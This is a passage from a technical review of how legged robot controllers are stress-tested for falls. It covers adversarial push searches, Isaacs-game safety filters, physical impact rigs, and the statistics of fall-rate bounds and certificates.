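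People are much worse than an automated adversary at toppling the robot. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, under the same force limit and with some control over the walking commands. Three succeeded, and their robots stayed up for between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary needed 1.4 seconds, even when it was limited to five changes a second and had no access to the joint readings.

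A stronger policy, used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robot competition, was harder to topple. The adversary could push each foot with up to 15 newtons, falsify the robot's estimated tilt by up to 3°, and change the walking commands by up to 0.5 metres per second. None of these was enough alone, but any two together made the robot fall. A search over forces alone would have missed the falls caused by a push combined with a tilt error. Shi and colleagues retrained the policy with a 5% chance that it would face the adversary instead of random disturbances. New adversaries then failed to topple it, even with tilt errors of up to 5°. The retrained policy followed speed commands almost as accurately as before, and its average error changed by less than 0.01 metres per second.

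Later work extended the method to other robots. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained adversaries against two simulated four-legged robots, ANYmal and Aliengo. *Keep on Going* (2025) attacked humanoid policies for walking and for imitating whole-body motions. It kept the smoothness penalty and gave the adversary simulator data that the policy never receives. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) trained a two-legged robot against an adversary, then measured how long it stayed up under constant forces. The robot's resistance became more even across directions. But constant pushes were among the tests that ANYmal had passed a thousand times, so this result doesn't show what the new policy's worst force is.

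### Why a failed search is not a proof

When an adversary fails, either no fatal sequence exists within its limits or the training didn't find one. The result can't distinguish the two.

Shi and colleagues showed that an adversarial search can easily miss a policy's failures. They first rewarded the adversary with the negative of the walking policy's reward, which made the robot walk badly but never made it fall. When they removed the penalty for each step without a failure from their full reward, the adversary again caused no falls. With the full reward, it caused falls after 240 rounds of training. Anyone who had tried only one of the two weaker rewards could have wrongly reported that the policy was robust.

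Each training run also tends to settle on one kind of attack, even if the policy has several weaknesses. Using different random seeds or rewards can uncover more, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee finding them all.

A failed search is stronger evidence of robustness if the same method can find a known weakness. Shi and colleagues trained a policy with forces that stayed within 45° of the forward and backward directions, which left sideways pushes as a known gap. The adversary made the robot fall by pushing it to the left, and after retraining, a second adversary did so by pushing it to the right. A report of a failed search should include such a check, along with the number of adversaries, their rewards, their training time and their limits on the size and rate of the force.

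Researchers can also use these searches to compare policies. Shi and colleagues reduced the permitted force until each policy withstood its adversary, and recorded the smallest range that still caused a fall. This range is an upper limit on what the policy can withstand, because a better adversary might make it fall with less force. Like all their results on forces, it comes from simulation.

### The game between controller and force

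An adversary of this kind attacks one fixed controller. A related calculation finds the states from which at least one controller could survive. If a robot falls from any other state, retraining the policy can't help, and either the starting states or the disturbance set must shrink.

The calculation treats control as a game. A margin g(x) is negative when the robot has failed and positive or zero otherwise. At each step the controller chooses an action u, the opponent chooses a force d from the disturbance set, and the robot moves to the state f(x, u, d). The *Isaacs equation*, named after the mathematician Rufus Isaacs, defines the value of a state:

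V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

V(x) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if the controller acts optimally and the force is the worst possible. The outer minimum is there because the smallest margin occurs either now or later.

For a simple case, V has a formula. Suppose a 35-kilogram body moves towards a wall at speed v. Its brakes can exert 100 newtons, and an unknown force of up to 60 newtons acts on it. The worst force pushes towards the wall and leaves 40 newtons for braking, a deceleration of 1.14 metres per second squared. If g is the distance p to the wall, then

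V = p − 0.44v²

At 1 metre per second and half a metre from the wall, V is about 0.06, so a body that brakes fully stays at least about 6 centimetres from the wall under any permitted force. At 0.4 metres V is negative, so the worst force causes a collision however hard the body brakes, although an undisturbed body could stop within 18 centimetres.

The *maximal robust safe set* consists of the states where V is at least zero. These are exactly the states from which some controller can avoid failure forever against every force in the disturbance set. Any failure-free invariant region that a formal verifier certifies for the same model and disturbance set must lie inside this safe set.

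The order of "max" and "min" matters. The controller commits to an action first, and the force may then depend on that action. Suppose a robot can step left or right while a push goes left or right, and the next state has these values:

| | Push to the left | Push to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Step left | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Step right | −0.1 | 0.2 |

Whichever step the controller picks, the worst push goes the other way, so the max-min value is −0.1 and the robot loses. If the push had to come first, the controller could step with it and get 0.2. The max-min order suits a real robot, which can't sense a push before it begins. This order is also cautious, because few real forces react to every action within 20 milliseconds. In the braking example the order makes no difference, since a push towards the wall is the worst one whatever the controller does.

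### Learning both sides of the game

Exact methods store V on a grid of states. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) puts the limit of these methods at five or six state variables. It describes the four-legged Go2 robot with 36, so a grid with ten points per variable would have 10³⁶ points.

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac approximated the game with neural networks in 2023. Their method, ISAACS, trains a controller, a disturbance network that chooses the force, and a *critic* that estimates the value Q of each combination of state, action and force. Training repeats three steps:

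1. The controller and the disturbance network act in a simulator, which records the states and margins that follow.
2. The critic moves its estimate towards (1 − γ)g′ + γ min{g′, Q′}, where g′ is the margin in the next state and Q′ the critic's own estimate there.
3. The controller changes its weights to raise the critic's estimate, while the disturbance network changes its weights to lower it.

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, which helps training converge but introduces an error. Suppose the next margin is 0.2 but failure will follow, so Q′ is −0.01. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.02 − 0.009 = 0.011, and the critic learns that a losing state is safe. With γ = 0.99, the target is −0.008, which is correctly negative. States that lead to failure only much later need a γ even closer to 1.

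The controller and the disturbance network can also keep adapting to each other without converging. *MADR* (2025) argues that ISAACS may be unstable or use training data inefficiently in complex tasks, and guides the learning with a planner instead. *MAGICS* keeps the three networks but makes the disturbance network learn faster than the controller, so that the disturbance stays close to the best response to the controller's current behaviour. The critic's updates also account for how both opponents will respond.

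Wang, Hu and colleagues prove that training converges to a local equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. At that equilibrium, no small change to the disturbance network's weights produces a more harmful force, but a very different pattern of pushes might still do more harm.

The pendulum experiments in *MAGICS* show how much a controller's measured success rate depends on the opponent. Against a disturbance network from conventional training, the conventional controller and the *MAGICS* controller both won about 80% of games. Against the disturbance network from *MAGICS*, the conventional controller won 61% and the *MAGICS* controller won 67%. Testing only against the weaker opponent would have overstated the robustness of both controllers and missed the difference between them.

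Wang, Hu and colleagues also tested a real Go2. They trained one policy with *MAGICS* and one with ISAACS, both in simulation with tugging forces of up to 50 newtons, about a third of the robot's weight. Each policy then served as the fallback in a safety filter, which switched control to that policy when the estimated value indicated danger. A person tugged the robot from different angles. With *MAGICS*, the robot stayed up for the full 25 seconds under forces that peaked above 120 newtons, but with ISAACS it failed under forces that peaked below 120 newtons.

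This hardware result is encouraging because the forces reached more than twice the training force. But there is only one recorded sequence of tugs per policy, and the two sequences differed. A person is also a weak adversary, as the 97 volunteers who failed to topple the simulated ANYmal showed. The robot withstood one series of forces that peaked above 120 newtons, which doesn't establish that it withstands every series up to 120 newtons, or even up to 50.

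*Gameplay filters*, which Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, use the trained opponents while the robot runs. Before accepting an action, the filter simulates a short match faster than real time. The simulated robot takes the proposed action and then follows its fallback policy, while the disturbance network applies adversarial forces. If the simulated robot fails, the filter rejects the action and uses the fallback. The decision therefore depends on the simulator instead of the critic's estimate, and the match tests only one adversary over a limited time.

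Another approach adjusts the disturbance set while the robot runs. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) uses it to keep a four-legged Go1 robot from colliding with obstacles. The method treats any deviation from a simplified model of the robot's motion as a disturbance and estimates the limits of this disturbance from recent motion. A network trained on solutions of the game then gives the value for those limits and the current laser scan. One filter can therefore serve many walking policies. However, because the limits are estimated from recent motion, they may be too small for a sudden shove.

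### The value function as a barrier

The simplest filter built on V accepts the proposed action unless the worst force could make V negative at the next step, in which case it switches to the fallback. In the braking example, at 1 metre per second and 50 updates per second, the body could coast until V fell to about 5 centimetres. The filter would then command the full 100 newtons at once.

In April 2026, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, proposed a smoother rule, the robust *Q-CBF*. They prove that V is itself a valid control barrier function, and that it protects the whole maximal safe set instead of a smaller region inside it. An action u is acceptable if

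min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x)), where Q(x, u, d) = min{ g(x), V(f(x, u, d)) }

Here β is an increasing function that is zero at zero and never exceeds its input. With β(r) = 0.9r, for example, V may lose at most a tenth of its value per step, even under the worst force. In the braking example at 1 metre per second, this rule requires no braking at V = 0.5 metres, about 50 newtons at 0.25 metres and 100 newtons at zero. The filter picks the acceptable action closest to the task policy's proposal.

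An acceptable action always exists because the best fallback action has a worst-case Q equal to V(x), which is at least β(V(x)). Every acceptable action leads to a next state with a value of at least β(V(x)), which is not negative. The next state is therefore also in the safe set, and the same argument applies to it. Once V and Q are known, the filter doesn't need the robot's equations.

Finding the worst force for every candidate action would take too long on a moving robot, so a disturbance network supplies it. The network trained against the fallback policy isn't enough, because the filter often chooses other actions. Oh and colleagues therefore train another network against many controllers saved at different stages of several training runs.

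They first tested the method on a pendulum that must stay within 60° of upright. Its angle θ follows

θ̈ = 10 sin θ + u/2 + (F/2) cos θ

with a control input u of up to 20 and a disturbance F of up to 2 in either direction. The system has only two state variables, so Oh and colleagues could compute the maximal safe set on a grid. The learned set nearly matched it, while two hand-designed barrier functions gave much smaller sets. The difference is easy to calculate for a pendulum passing through upright. Full control against the worst disturbance can still stop it before 60° if it moves at up to about 3 radians per second. The better of the hand-designed barriers allows 1 radian per second and the other 0.5.

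For each filter, Oh and colleagues then computed a new worst disturbance against the finished controller and ran 20 trajectories starting near the edge of the filter's set. The pendulum did not fail under any of the three filters. The learned filter's advantage was therefore its larger set, which allowed the pendulum far more freedom.

The larger test used a simulated Go2 with 36 state variables. The robot had to walk across the map while a force of up to 50 newtons could act in any direction at any point on its torso. A trial counted as a failure if any monitored corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground.

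| Controller | Safe trials out of 50 | Safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 8 | 16% |
| With the switching filter | 19 | 38% |
| With the robust Q-CBF | 50 | 100% |

The switching filter kept alternating between the task policy and the fallback, so the robot made little progress. The Q-CBF changed the task policy's actions much less, and the robot walked steadily.

### What the 100% result covers

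The theorem applies to the exact V and Q. On the Go2, both are neural network estimates learned from sampled motion with a discount factor, and the theorem does not bound their error. If the critic overestimates the value of an action near the edge of the safe set, the filter can accept an action that leads to a fall.

For the neural version, Oh and colleagues prove a weaker, local result. They assume that no small change to the disturbance network's weights would lower the critic's estimate for any state and action. An action that passes the filter's test against this network then also passes against every network with similar weights. This may not include a network that pushes the other side of the torso, since its weights could be very different. The result also covers only the critic's estimates, which may be wrong about the robot.

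The choice of adversary also limits the experiment. In all 50 trials, the network that pushed the robot was the one the Q-CBF used to predict the worst force, so the filter could predict the force that would follow each candidate action. This may have given it an advantage over the switching filter, whose fallback policy had trained against a different disturbance network.

The pendulum test avoided this problem because it computed a new disturbance for each finished filter. The equivalent for the Go2 would be to freeze the policy and the filter, then train several new adversaries against both together under the same 50-newton limit. The second attack on ANYmal succeeded this way. Without such a test, the 50 safe trials cover only one adversary in one simulator, and even for that adversary they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

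Oh and colleagues suggest checking the learned filter afterwards, either by statistical calibration or by simulated matches like those in gameplay filters. Statistical calibration would give a probability instead of a proof.

### Safe before and after a jump

A filter that only prevents failure can succeed by stopping the robot from doing its job. In September 2026, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Winning a Won Game*, described a filter for tasks in which a robot has to reach a target safely and then stay there, a requirement called *reach-avoid-stay*. They solve two games in order:

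1. In the stay game, leaving the target counts as a failure. Its solution is the set of target states in which the robot can remain safely under every permitted force.
2. In the reach game, the robot has to get to one of those states. Entering the target in any other state, such as landing off balance, counts as a failure.

The value of the reach game is

V_R(x) = min{ g_R(x), max{ ℓ_R(x), max over u of min over d of V_R(f(x, u, d)) } }

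where g_R is the safety margin for this game, and ℓ_R is positive or zero once the robot has reached a state in which it can stay. The additional "max" means that the robot can win either by having arrived or by arriving later. The filter uses V_R as its barrier on the way and the stay game's value after arrival.

The test required a Go2 to jump a 25-centimetre gap, although its task policy could only walk towards the far side. In simulation, a disturbance network applied forces of up to 30 newtons anywhere on the torso. Each filter ran for 1,000 episodes.

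| Filter | Avoided failure | Reached the far side | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids failure only | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reaches the target safely | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Reaches it and stays safe | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The filter in the top row avoided failure almost as often as the one in the bottom row, but it hardly ever let the robot cross. The two would rank about equally if failure were defined only as a fall.

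With exact values, the filter would never lose from a state in which winning was possible, apart from borderline cases. Some of the 13% of episodes that failed may have started from states in which the robot could not win, and errors in the networks must account for the rest. Even with exact values, the theorem guarantees only that the robot can still complete the task, not that it ever does. *Winning a Won Game* acknowledges that the guarantees don't automatically extend to learned values. The simulated forces again came from the filter's own disturbance network. A real Go2 also jumped the gap, landed and stayed safe, but that demonstration provides no success rate.

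A task policy can also be trained with the filter running. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained filters with *MAGICS* and used the Q-CBF rule for four-legged robots that race each other to a touchdown line. The policies trained this way adapted to the filter's corrections. The adversary here is another robot rather than an external force, but measuring its strength raises the same difficulty. Wu and colleagues rate each policy by its results against the strongest opponent they evaluated, and an opponent they didn't train might do better.

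### Disturbances in a learned world model

All these games need a simulator in which someone can apply a force. A good simulator is hard to build for some tasks, such as sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. A *world model* is a neural network that learns from recorded camera images and actions to predict what happens next. It represents each situation as a list of numbers, called a latent state, and none of these numbers is a position or a force in newtons.

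*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, October 2026) defines a disturbance as a change to the world model's prediction. The model predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state, and an adversary network shifts this distribution towards failure. To prevent the adversary from producing impossible outcomes, the method requires the shifted distribution to stay close to the original and the predicted states to resemble those in the training data.

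The method sets a limit on the mismatch between the predicted and the observed next state, using recordings that the model hasn't trained on. It finds the largest mismatch in each recording and chooses the limit so that, for example, 99% of new recordings made under the same conditions would stay within it. This procedure is called conformal prediction. The controller and the adversary then play the Isaacs game inside the world model.

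In a test of the approach against known disturbances, a simulated car drove at 1 metre per second and had to avoid a circle with a radius of 25 centimetres. In one version, its steering sometimes reversed without warning. In the other, an unknown drift of up to 0.3 metres per second acted along each axis. The table gives the failure rates over 1,000 planned drives, half of which would have ended in the circle under the worst disturbance.

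| Safety filter | Reversed steering | Unknown drift |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 11.4% | 21.8% |
| Worst of ten sampled predictions | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| Learned adversary | 3.8% | 2.1% |

On a real Franka arm with a safety filter, using the adversary reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. When the arm instead chose among several candidate actions, planning against the adversary raised its success rate from 35% to 70%.

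The condition that keeps the adversary plausible also excludes outcomes unlike the recorded ones. If nobody pushed the arm while the data was collected, the adversary can't represent a hard push, and the filter doesn't prepare for one. Seo and Bajcsy calibrate the limits for new recordings that resemble the old ones, and recordings made under an unfamiliar force don't. The disturbance set has no units of force, so an outside tester can't work out from it how hard to push the robot.

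## Push tests and what their statistics support

Push tests on a real robot avoid the simulator's errors but need a push that another laboratory can repeat. For decades, researchers have shoved legged robots by hand, kicked them, poked them with hockey sticks and thrown yoga balls at them. These pushes are hard to repeat, so if one robot falls and another doesn't, nobody can tell whether the second robot had a better controller or was pushed less hard.

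### Making a push repeatable

*Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024) describes a cheap rig that uses a weight on a rope to test Digit, a humanoid robot, while it stands still. The rope pulls on the robot 122 centimetres above the floor, and a microcontroller disconnects the weight after a preset time. The main tests used forces of 79 to 214 newtons for 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, or impulses of about 16 to 107 newton-seconds.

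These forces are nominal, because the weight accelerates downward if the robot gives way, which reduces the pull. At an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, a pull of 214 newtons drops to 192. A robot that yields therefore receives a smaller push than one that stands firm, and the difference is not recorded unless the rope has a load cell.

*Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) strikes the robot instead of pulling it, using a device borrowed from research on vehicle safety and sports injuries. Compressed air drives a 6.4-kilogram ram into the front of the robot, Digit, 99 centimetres above the floor. The air pressure sets the ram's peak speed. Between 1.5 and 4.4 metres per second, the measured speeds stayed within 0.1 metres per second of a straight-line fit, so the ram's momentum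 is repeatable to about 0.6 newton-seconds.

Digit walked in place during these tests. Weng and colleagues deliberately left the gait phase at impact to chance because controllers step differently, and the team considered it unfair to test them all at one prescribed phase. The robot also drifted and swayed, and the ram reached it an average of 0.045 seconds after the ram's peak speed.

Weng and colleagues argue that testers should specify momentum instead of force. The force depends on how long the contact lasts, which the robot influences. At high speeds, the ram slowed down faster against one controller than against another. The ram's momentum before contact depends only on the rig, but it can differ from the impulse the robot receives. A ram that hits at 4 metres per second and stops delivers 25.6 newton-seconds, while one that bounces back at 1 metre per second delivers 32. Recording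 the ram's speed after impact shows whether it stopped or bounced.

In a pendulum test, gravity sets the impact speed. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) reports a test in which a 500-gram steel ball, 50 millimetres across, swung from a fixed height into the body of a standing Go2 running its manufacturer's software. If such a ball dropped by 1 metre, it would have a momentum of 2.2 newton-seconds, less than a tenth of the ram's at 4.4 metres per second. The robot's feet always started in the same 25-by-40-centimetre rectangle, but the controller held the body slightly differently each time, so the ball didn't always hit the same spot. Chen and Weng measured how far the robot had shifted and turned once it stood still again, rather than counting falls.

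| Rig | What the tester controls | What still varies |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on a rope | Nominal force, duration, height and direction | Actual force, exact posture |
| Linear impactor | Momentum before contact, height and direction | Gait phase, contact time, impulse received |
| Pendulum | Momentum before contact, position of the feet | Body pose, point of impact, contact time |

### A harder push can be easier to survive

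Weng and colleagues hit the robot Digit 36 times under three controllers. One was model-based, one combined a learned planner with a model-based lower level, and the third was an earlier version of the manufacturer's controller. With the learned planner, the robot recovered from an impact at 3.214 metres per second and fell at 3.216. With the manufacturer's controller, it fell at 3.89 metres per second but recovered at 4.23, an impact with 9% more momentum.

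van Marum and colleagues saw the same pattern in a fully learned controller. When the rope pulled sideways, the robot sometimes coped better with a larger impulse than with a smaller one. Gait phase can't explain this, because the robot was standing.

A robot can by chance withstand a larger push and fall at a smaller one, even if the risk of falling never decreases as the push grows. Van Marum and colleagues made up to five trials per setting and stopped at the first fall to protect the robot. If the true risk of falling is 20% per trial at both a smaller and a larger force, the robot has a 22% chance of passing all five trials at the larger force but falling at least once at the smaller. Stopping at the first fall also makes it hard to tell a push that always topples the robot from one that does so once in five attempts.

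However, the reversal could plausibly be real. A controller may keep both feet planted under a moderate push until it is too late to step, but step at once under a strong one. In a walking robot, the timing of a push within the stride can easily matter more than a 9% difference in momentum. Gaps in training are another possible reason. The controller that van Marum and colleagues tested had trained on pushes of 200 to 800 newtons lasting 20 milliseconds, or 4 to 16 newton-seconds, so the rig's impulses began roughly where the training range ended. After retraining with pushes of 20 to 200 newtons lasting 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, the robot passed every test. It also withstood the rig's maximum push, 258 newtons for half a second, in all four directions.

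A robot that survives a 200-newton push is not necessarily as safe at 100 newtons, because risk may not rise steadily with force. Passing at 200 newtons is therefore evidence only about pushes of 200 newtons, and testers can't rely on the largest push in the disturbance set to cover the rest. The same limit applies to direction, duration and point of contact, so a test has to sample the whole set.

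The largest push a robot survived is also a flawed measure on its own because it tends to grow with the number of attempts. If a robot survives a certain hard push one time in ten, it has an 88% chance of surviving at least one of twenty attempts. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025) pushed Bolt, a small two-legged robot, more than 300 times with a force-sensing stick and reported the largest impulse it withstood in each 45° sector. One corner appeared unusually robust, which they attribute to too few pushes there.

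The measure can also rank controllers wrongly. In the impactor study, the manufacturer's controller survived a blow of 27.1 newton-seconds. Weng and colleagues credit the model-based controller with surviving 26.4 newton-seconds, about the same as an Olympic boxer's straight punch, but they judged it the best controller on the statistics.

### What a run without falls supports

Suppose each push has the same unknown probability p of causing a fall, independently of the others. The chance of n pushes without a fall is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Values of p that make this chance smaller than 5% are hard to reconcile with a clean run. The 95% upper bound is the value at which the chance is exactly 5%:

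p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Pushes without a fall | 95% upper bound on the fall probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Five successes at one setting, as in the rope tests, are compatible with a robot that falls almost half the time. Showing a fall rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 pushes without a fall, or about 250 hours at five minutes per push. If the robot falls once, the requirement rises to about 4,700 pushes.

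The tester has to fix the number of pushes in advance. Someone who plans 50, sees a fall and keeps pushing until the bound looks acceptable gives the robot several chances to pass, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The usual textbook confidence interval, based on the t-distribution, is misleading when the robot stays upright in all five trials. It estimates uncertainty from the spread of the results, and five identical results have no spread, so the interval shrinks to a single point at a fall rate of zero.

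The formula also requires every push to be an independent draw from unchanged conditions. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2025) adapts a standard positioning test for industrial arms and reports three runs on each of two robots. Results for a UR10e arm were practically identical across runs, with an average displacement of 0.017 millimetres, while the averages and spreads for a G1 humanoid differed noticeably from run to run. The paper also cites earlier criticism that real robots drift as they repeat a motion. Fifty pushes made in short morning sessions are poor evidence of how a robot will respond after its motors have been hot for hours. Randomising the order of the pushes and logging temperature and battery voltage would at least reveal such drift.

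### The bound covers only the pushes sampled

Even if the trials are independent, p is the fall rate only for the mix of pushes tested. Suppose a robot always falls when pushed from the left and never otherwise. If 1% of the test pushes come from the left, the robot has a 61% chance of completing 50 trials without a fall, and the resulting upper bound of 5.8% is correct for that mix. In a warehouse where 20% of pushes come from the left, the same robot falls after 20% of pushes.

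Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024), in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, accordingly define risk relative to a target distribution, which describes the conditions the robot will meet in use. Testers don't have to sample from it directly. In *importance sampling*, they choose dangerous pushes more often and correct for this afterwards:

estimated risk = average over all tests of (1 for a fall, 0 otherwise) × (frequency in use ÷ frequency in the test)

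If hard shoves make up 1% of pushes in use but 50% of test pushes, each fall from a hard shove in testing is weighted by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If 100 test pushes produce ten such falls and no others, the estimated risk of a fall in use is 0.2% per push. A trained adversary can supply severe test pushes, but estimating risk from the resulting falls requires knowing how often such pushes occur in use and how likely the adversary was to choose them.

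Two laboratories using importance sampling can still get different answers. Capito and colleagues repeated a published test of a simulated self-driving car 100 times and got 100 different risk estimates. The number of simulated drives before the test stopped also varied widely. They propose rounding the estimate so that two runs are likely to agree exactly. Their formula for a simple version of this method gives about 660,000 tests for two runs to agree nine times out of ten, with an error of at most 5 percentage points at 99% confidence. Running that many tests is practical in simulation but not with a ram.

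### Betting with a bank of simulators

In August 2026, Chen and Weng proposed a way to use simulation to supplement a few real trials. Their method produces an interval for an average score between 0 and 1, such as the fall rate or a scaled position error. It lets the tester look at the results after every trial and stop at any time.

The inputs are the real trials and a bank of simulators. Each simulator contributes only two numbers, the mean and the variance of the score it predicts. For every candidate value μ of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that μ is wrong. Each round has five steps:

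1. Average the simulators' means and variances, weighted by the current trust in each simulator, to get a prediction m with variance v.
2. For each candidate μ, set the stake λ = κ(m − μ)/(v + (m − μ)²), where κ is between 0 and 1 and sets how aggressive the bets are. Limit the stake so that no result can reduce the wealth to zero.
3. Run one real trial and record its score y.
4. Multiply the wealth for each candidate by 1 + λ(y − μ).
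5. Raise the trust in simulators that made y likely and lower it in the others.

The method discards every candidate whose wealth has ever reached 20. The *certificate* is the interval that spans the remaining candidates.

If μ is the true average, y − μ averages zero, and because the gambler fixes the stake before seeing y, the game is fair and the expected wealth never grows. By Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the method keeps the true average at every round with a probability of at least 95%. The simulators affect only the stakes, so bad simulators widen the interval but don't invalidate it.

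In this example, y = 1 means a fall and the candidate fall rate is μ = 20%. If the simulators predict a fall rate of 2%, the formula with κ = 1 gives a stake of −3.5. The largest stake that can't lead to negative wealth is −1.25, and a safety margin of 10% makes it −1.125. Each push without a fall then multiplies the wealth by 1.225, so 15 successes rule out a fall rate of 20%. A fall multiplies the wealth by 0.1, and recovering that loss takes about 12 further successes.

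This example also shows that, however good the simulators are, the betting method can't certify a fall rate below 0.1% with fewer than about 3,000 real pushes. Even without the margin, a success multiplies the wealth by at most 1/(1 − μ), so after n successes the wealth is at most 1/(1 − μ)ⁿ. This limit reaches 20 exactly when (1 − μ)ⁿ falls to 5%, which is the bound for a run without falls. The method's advantages are that it can use measurements on a continuous scale and allows testing to stop early.

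Chen and Weng tested the method on synthetic data, a G1 following joystick commands, a mobile manipulator and the Go2 struck by the steel ball. On average, their intervals were 52% narrower than those of nine other methods. The reduction was 32% with at most 30 trials and 10% with at most ten. A deliberately biased bank of seven simulators still narrowed the intervals by 23% on average, but with a spread of 60 percentage points, which suggests that the bank sometimes widened them.

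No matching simulator runs existed for the recorded Go2 impacts, so Chen and Weng used banks of artificial probability distributions, one of which contained 756. The gain came from having some distribution in the bank with roughly the right mean and variance, so the result doesn't show that simulating a Go2 helps. The G1 test used three variants of a physically simulated G1 with different properties, such as joint damping. They did about as well as the much larger artificial banks, and their intervals narrowed faster at the start.

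Other methods of adding simulation to real tests have stricter requirements. Chen and Weng describe one that assumes a limit on the gap between simulation and reality, and its guarantee fails if the gap exceeds that limit. Another requires matched pairs of real and simulated trials. For a push test, that would mean reproducing the robot's pose and gait phase at the moment of impact.

A certificate for an average also doesn't show how extreme individual results can be, so a claim about falls needs a score that counts falls. A Go2 that shifts by 2 centimetres on average may shift by 2 centimetres on every push, or by 40 centimetres on one push in twenty and not at all on the rest.

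### Statistical verification in simulation

When simulated trials take little compute, engineers can run enough of them to support a strong statistical claim about a policy before it reaches the hardware. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (August 2026) built this check into training in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*. Their method uses scenarios, each consisting of a starting state, drawn uniformly from an ellipsoid around the target state, and a sequence of disturbances.

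The software first optimises a policy on a small set of scenarios. It then draws new scenarios at random and checks whether the policy breaks a safety limit or performs below the guaranteed level. It adds any failures to the training set, improves the policy, and restarts verification from scratch. If the policy passes all 459 new scenarios, its failure probability is at most 1% with 99% confidence, by the formula for clean runs with 1% in place of 5%. The software then enlarges the ellipsoid along one axis and repeats the process until no axis can be enlarged further.

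Curcio and colleagues tested the method on a pole balanced on a cart and on a quadrotor with twelve state variables. The verified regions were 6.14 times as large on the cart and 224 times as large on the quadrotor as the regions mathematically certified for a conventional controller. Both ratios correspond to stretching each axis by about 57% on average, and the quadrotor's is larger because its state space has more dimensions. Four policies from standard reinforcement learning methods all failed verification on both systems. In the enlarged regions, they broke the safety limits in 7% to 20% of scenarios on the cart and in 15% to 54% on the quadrotor.

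The guarantee covers a fixed length of time, the simulator's physics and the chosen distribution of scenarios. In high dimensions, that distribution can put most of its samples near the edge of the set. A twelve-dimensional ellipsoid half the size in every direction has only 1/4,096 of the volume, so uniform sampling almost never starts the quadrotor near its target. This matters little for starting states, because successful flights pass through the middle region anyway, but it would matter for pushes. If a tester drew twelve numbers describing a push in the same way, nearly all the pushes would be close to the limits of the set, and the tester could miss a weakness to moderate ones.

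The simulated disturbances were noise in the sensor readings and commands, and only the Curr-ES-R variant trained with them. On hardware, a powerful fan blew at the cart and the quadrotor. Curr-ES-R tracked its targets best on the quadrotor, while the conventional controller failed in the wind. These results are encouraging evidence of robustness, but the 1% bound doesn't apply to the fan tests because the fan's force was not among the verified disturbances.

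A policy that passes verification may still fail in a different simulator or on hardware. The policies from the first stage of training had passed verification on the smallest ellipsoid, but neither first-stage quadrotor policy completed a course of waypoints in a more detailed simulator. The first-stage cart-pole policy trained without noise failed to balance the pole on the real cart.

The 99% confidence also applies only to a single verification. If twenty policies, each with a failure rate just above 1%, went through the check, there would be an 18% chance that at least one passed. A developer who keeps retraining until a policy passes should therefore require a higher confidence level each time, or run one final check on new scenarios.

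### Where the standards stand

Manufacturers do not yet have a published standard for how to push a legged robot and what result counts as a pass. The closest project is WK86916 at the standards body ASTM, and Chen and Weng ran their pendulum test under it. ASTM's *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023) lists a start date of 22 June 2023 and gives the lack of any standard in the area as the reason for the project. The scope covers test methods and terminology, but the entries for ballot and status are empty. The technical contact is Bowen Weng, who co-wrote the impactor and pendulum studies.

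The International Organization for Standardization has gone further with walking in general, publishing ISO 18646-5, on the locomotion of legged service robots, in July (ISO, 2026). According to its summary, the standard describes methods for evaluating performance and is "not intended for the verification or validation of safety requirements". The summary doesn't mention pushes. A Russian news report, *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* ("The world's first standard for walking robots"), lists stairs, slopes and obstacles. The full text may contain a push test, but this is unconfirmed. Even if it does, a manufacturer might be able to skip the test, because according to ISO the final draft did not specify which aspects of performance to test for a given type of robot.

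ISO 25785-1 is a safety standard under development for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft. According to ZDNet Korea (2026), the project was approved in May 2025, with publication planned for about May 2028, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* (2026) shows that work on a European version began in January 2026. A central concern is that such a robot can fall when it loses power, and Mint reports that some humanoids now approach 200 pounds (90 kilograms). A push test would not cover that hazard, since the controller can't respond to a push without power.

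### When the policy changes after the test

Developers often retrain a policy after it has passed its tests, and retraining can change its response to any push. Van Marum and colleagues changed only the simulated pushes and the timing of commands in training, and a controller that had failed completely under the strongest backward pull then passed every trial. Retraining could also introduce a new weakness. The earlier trials tested the old policy, so they don't count towards a statistical bound for the new one.

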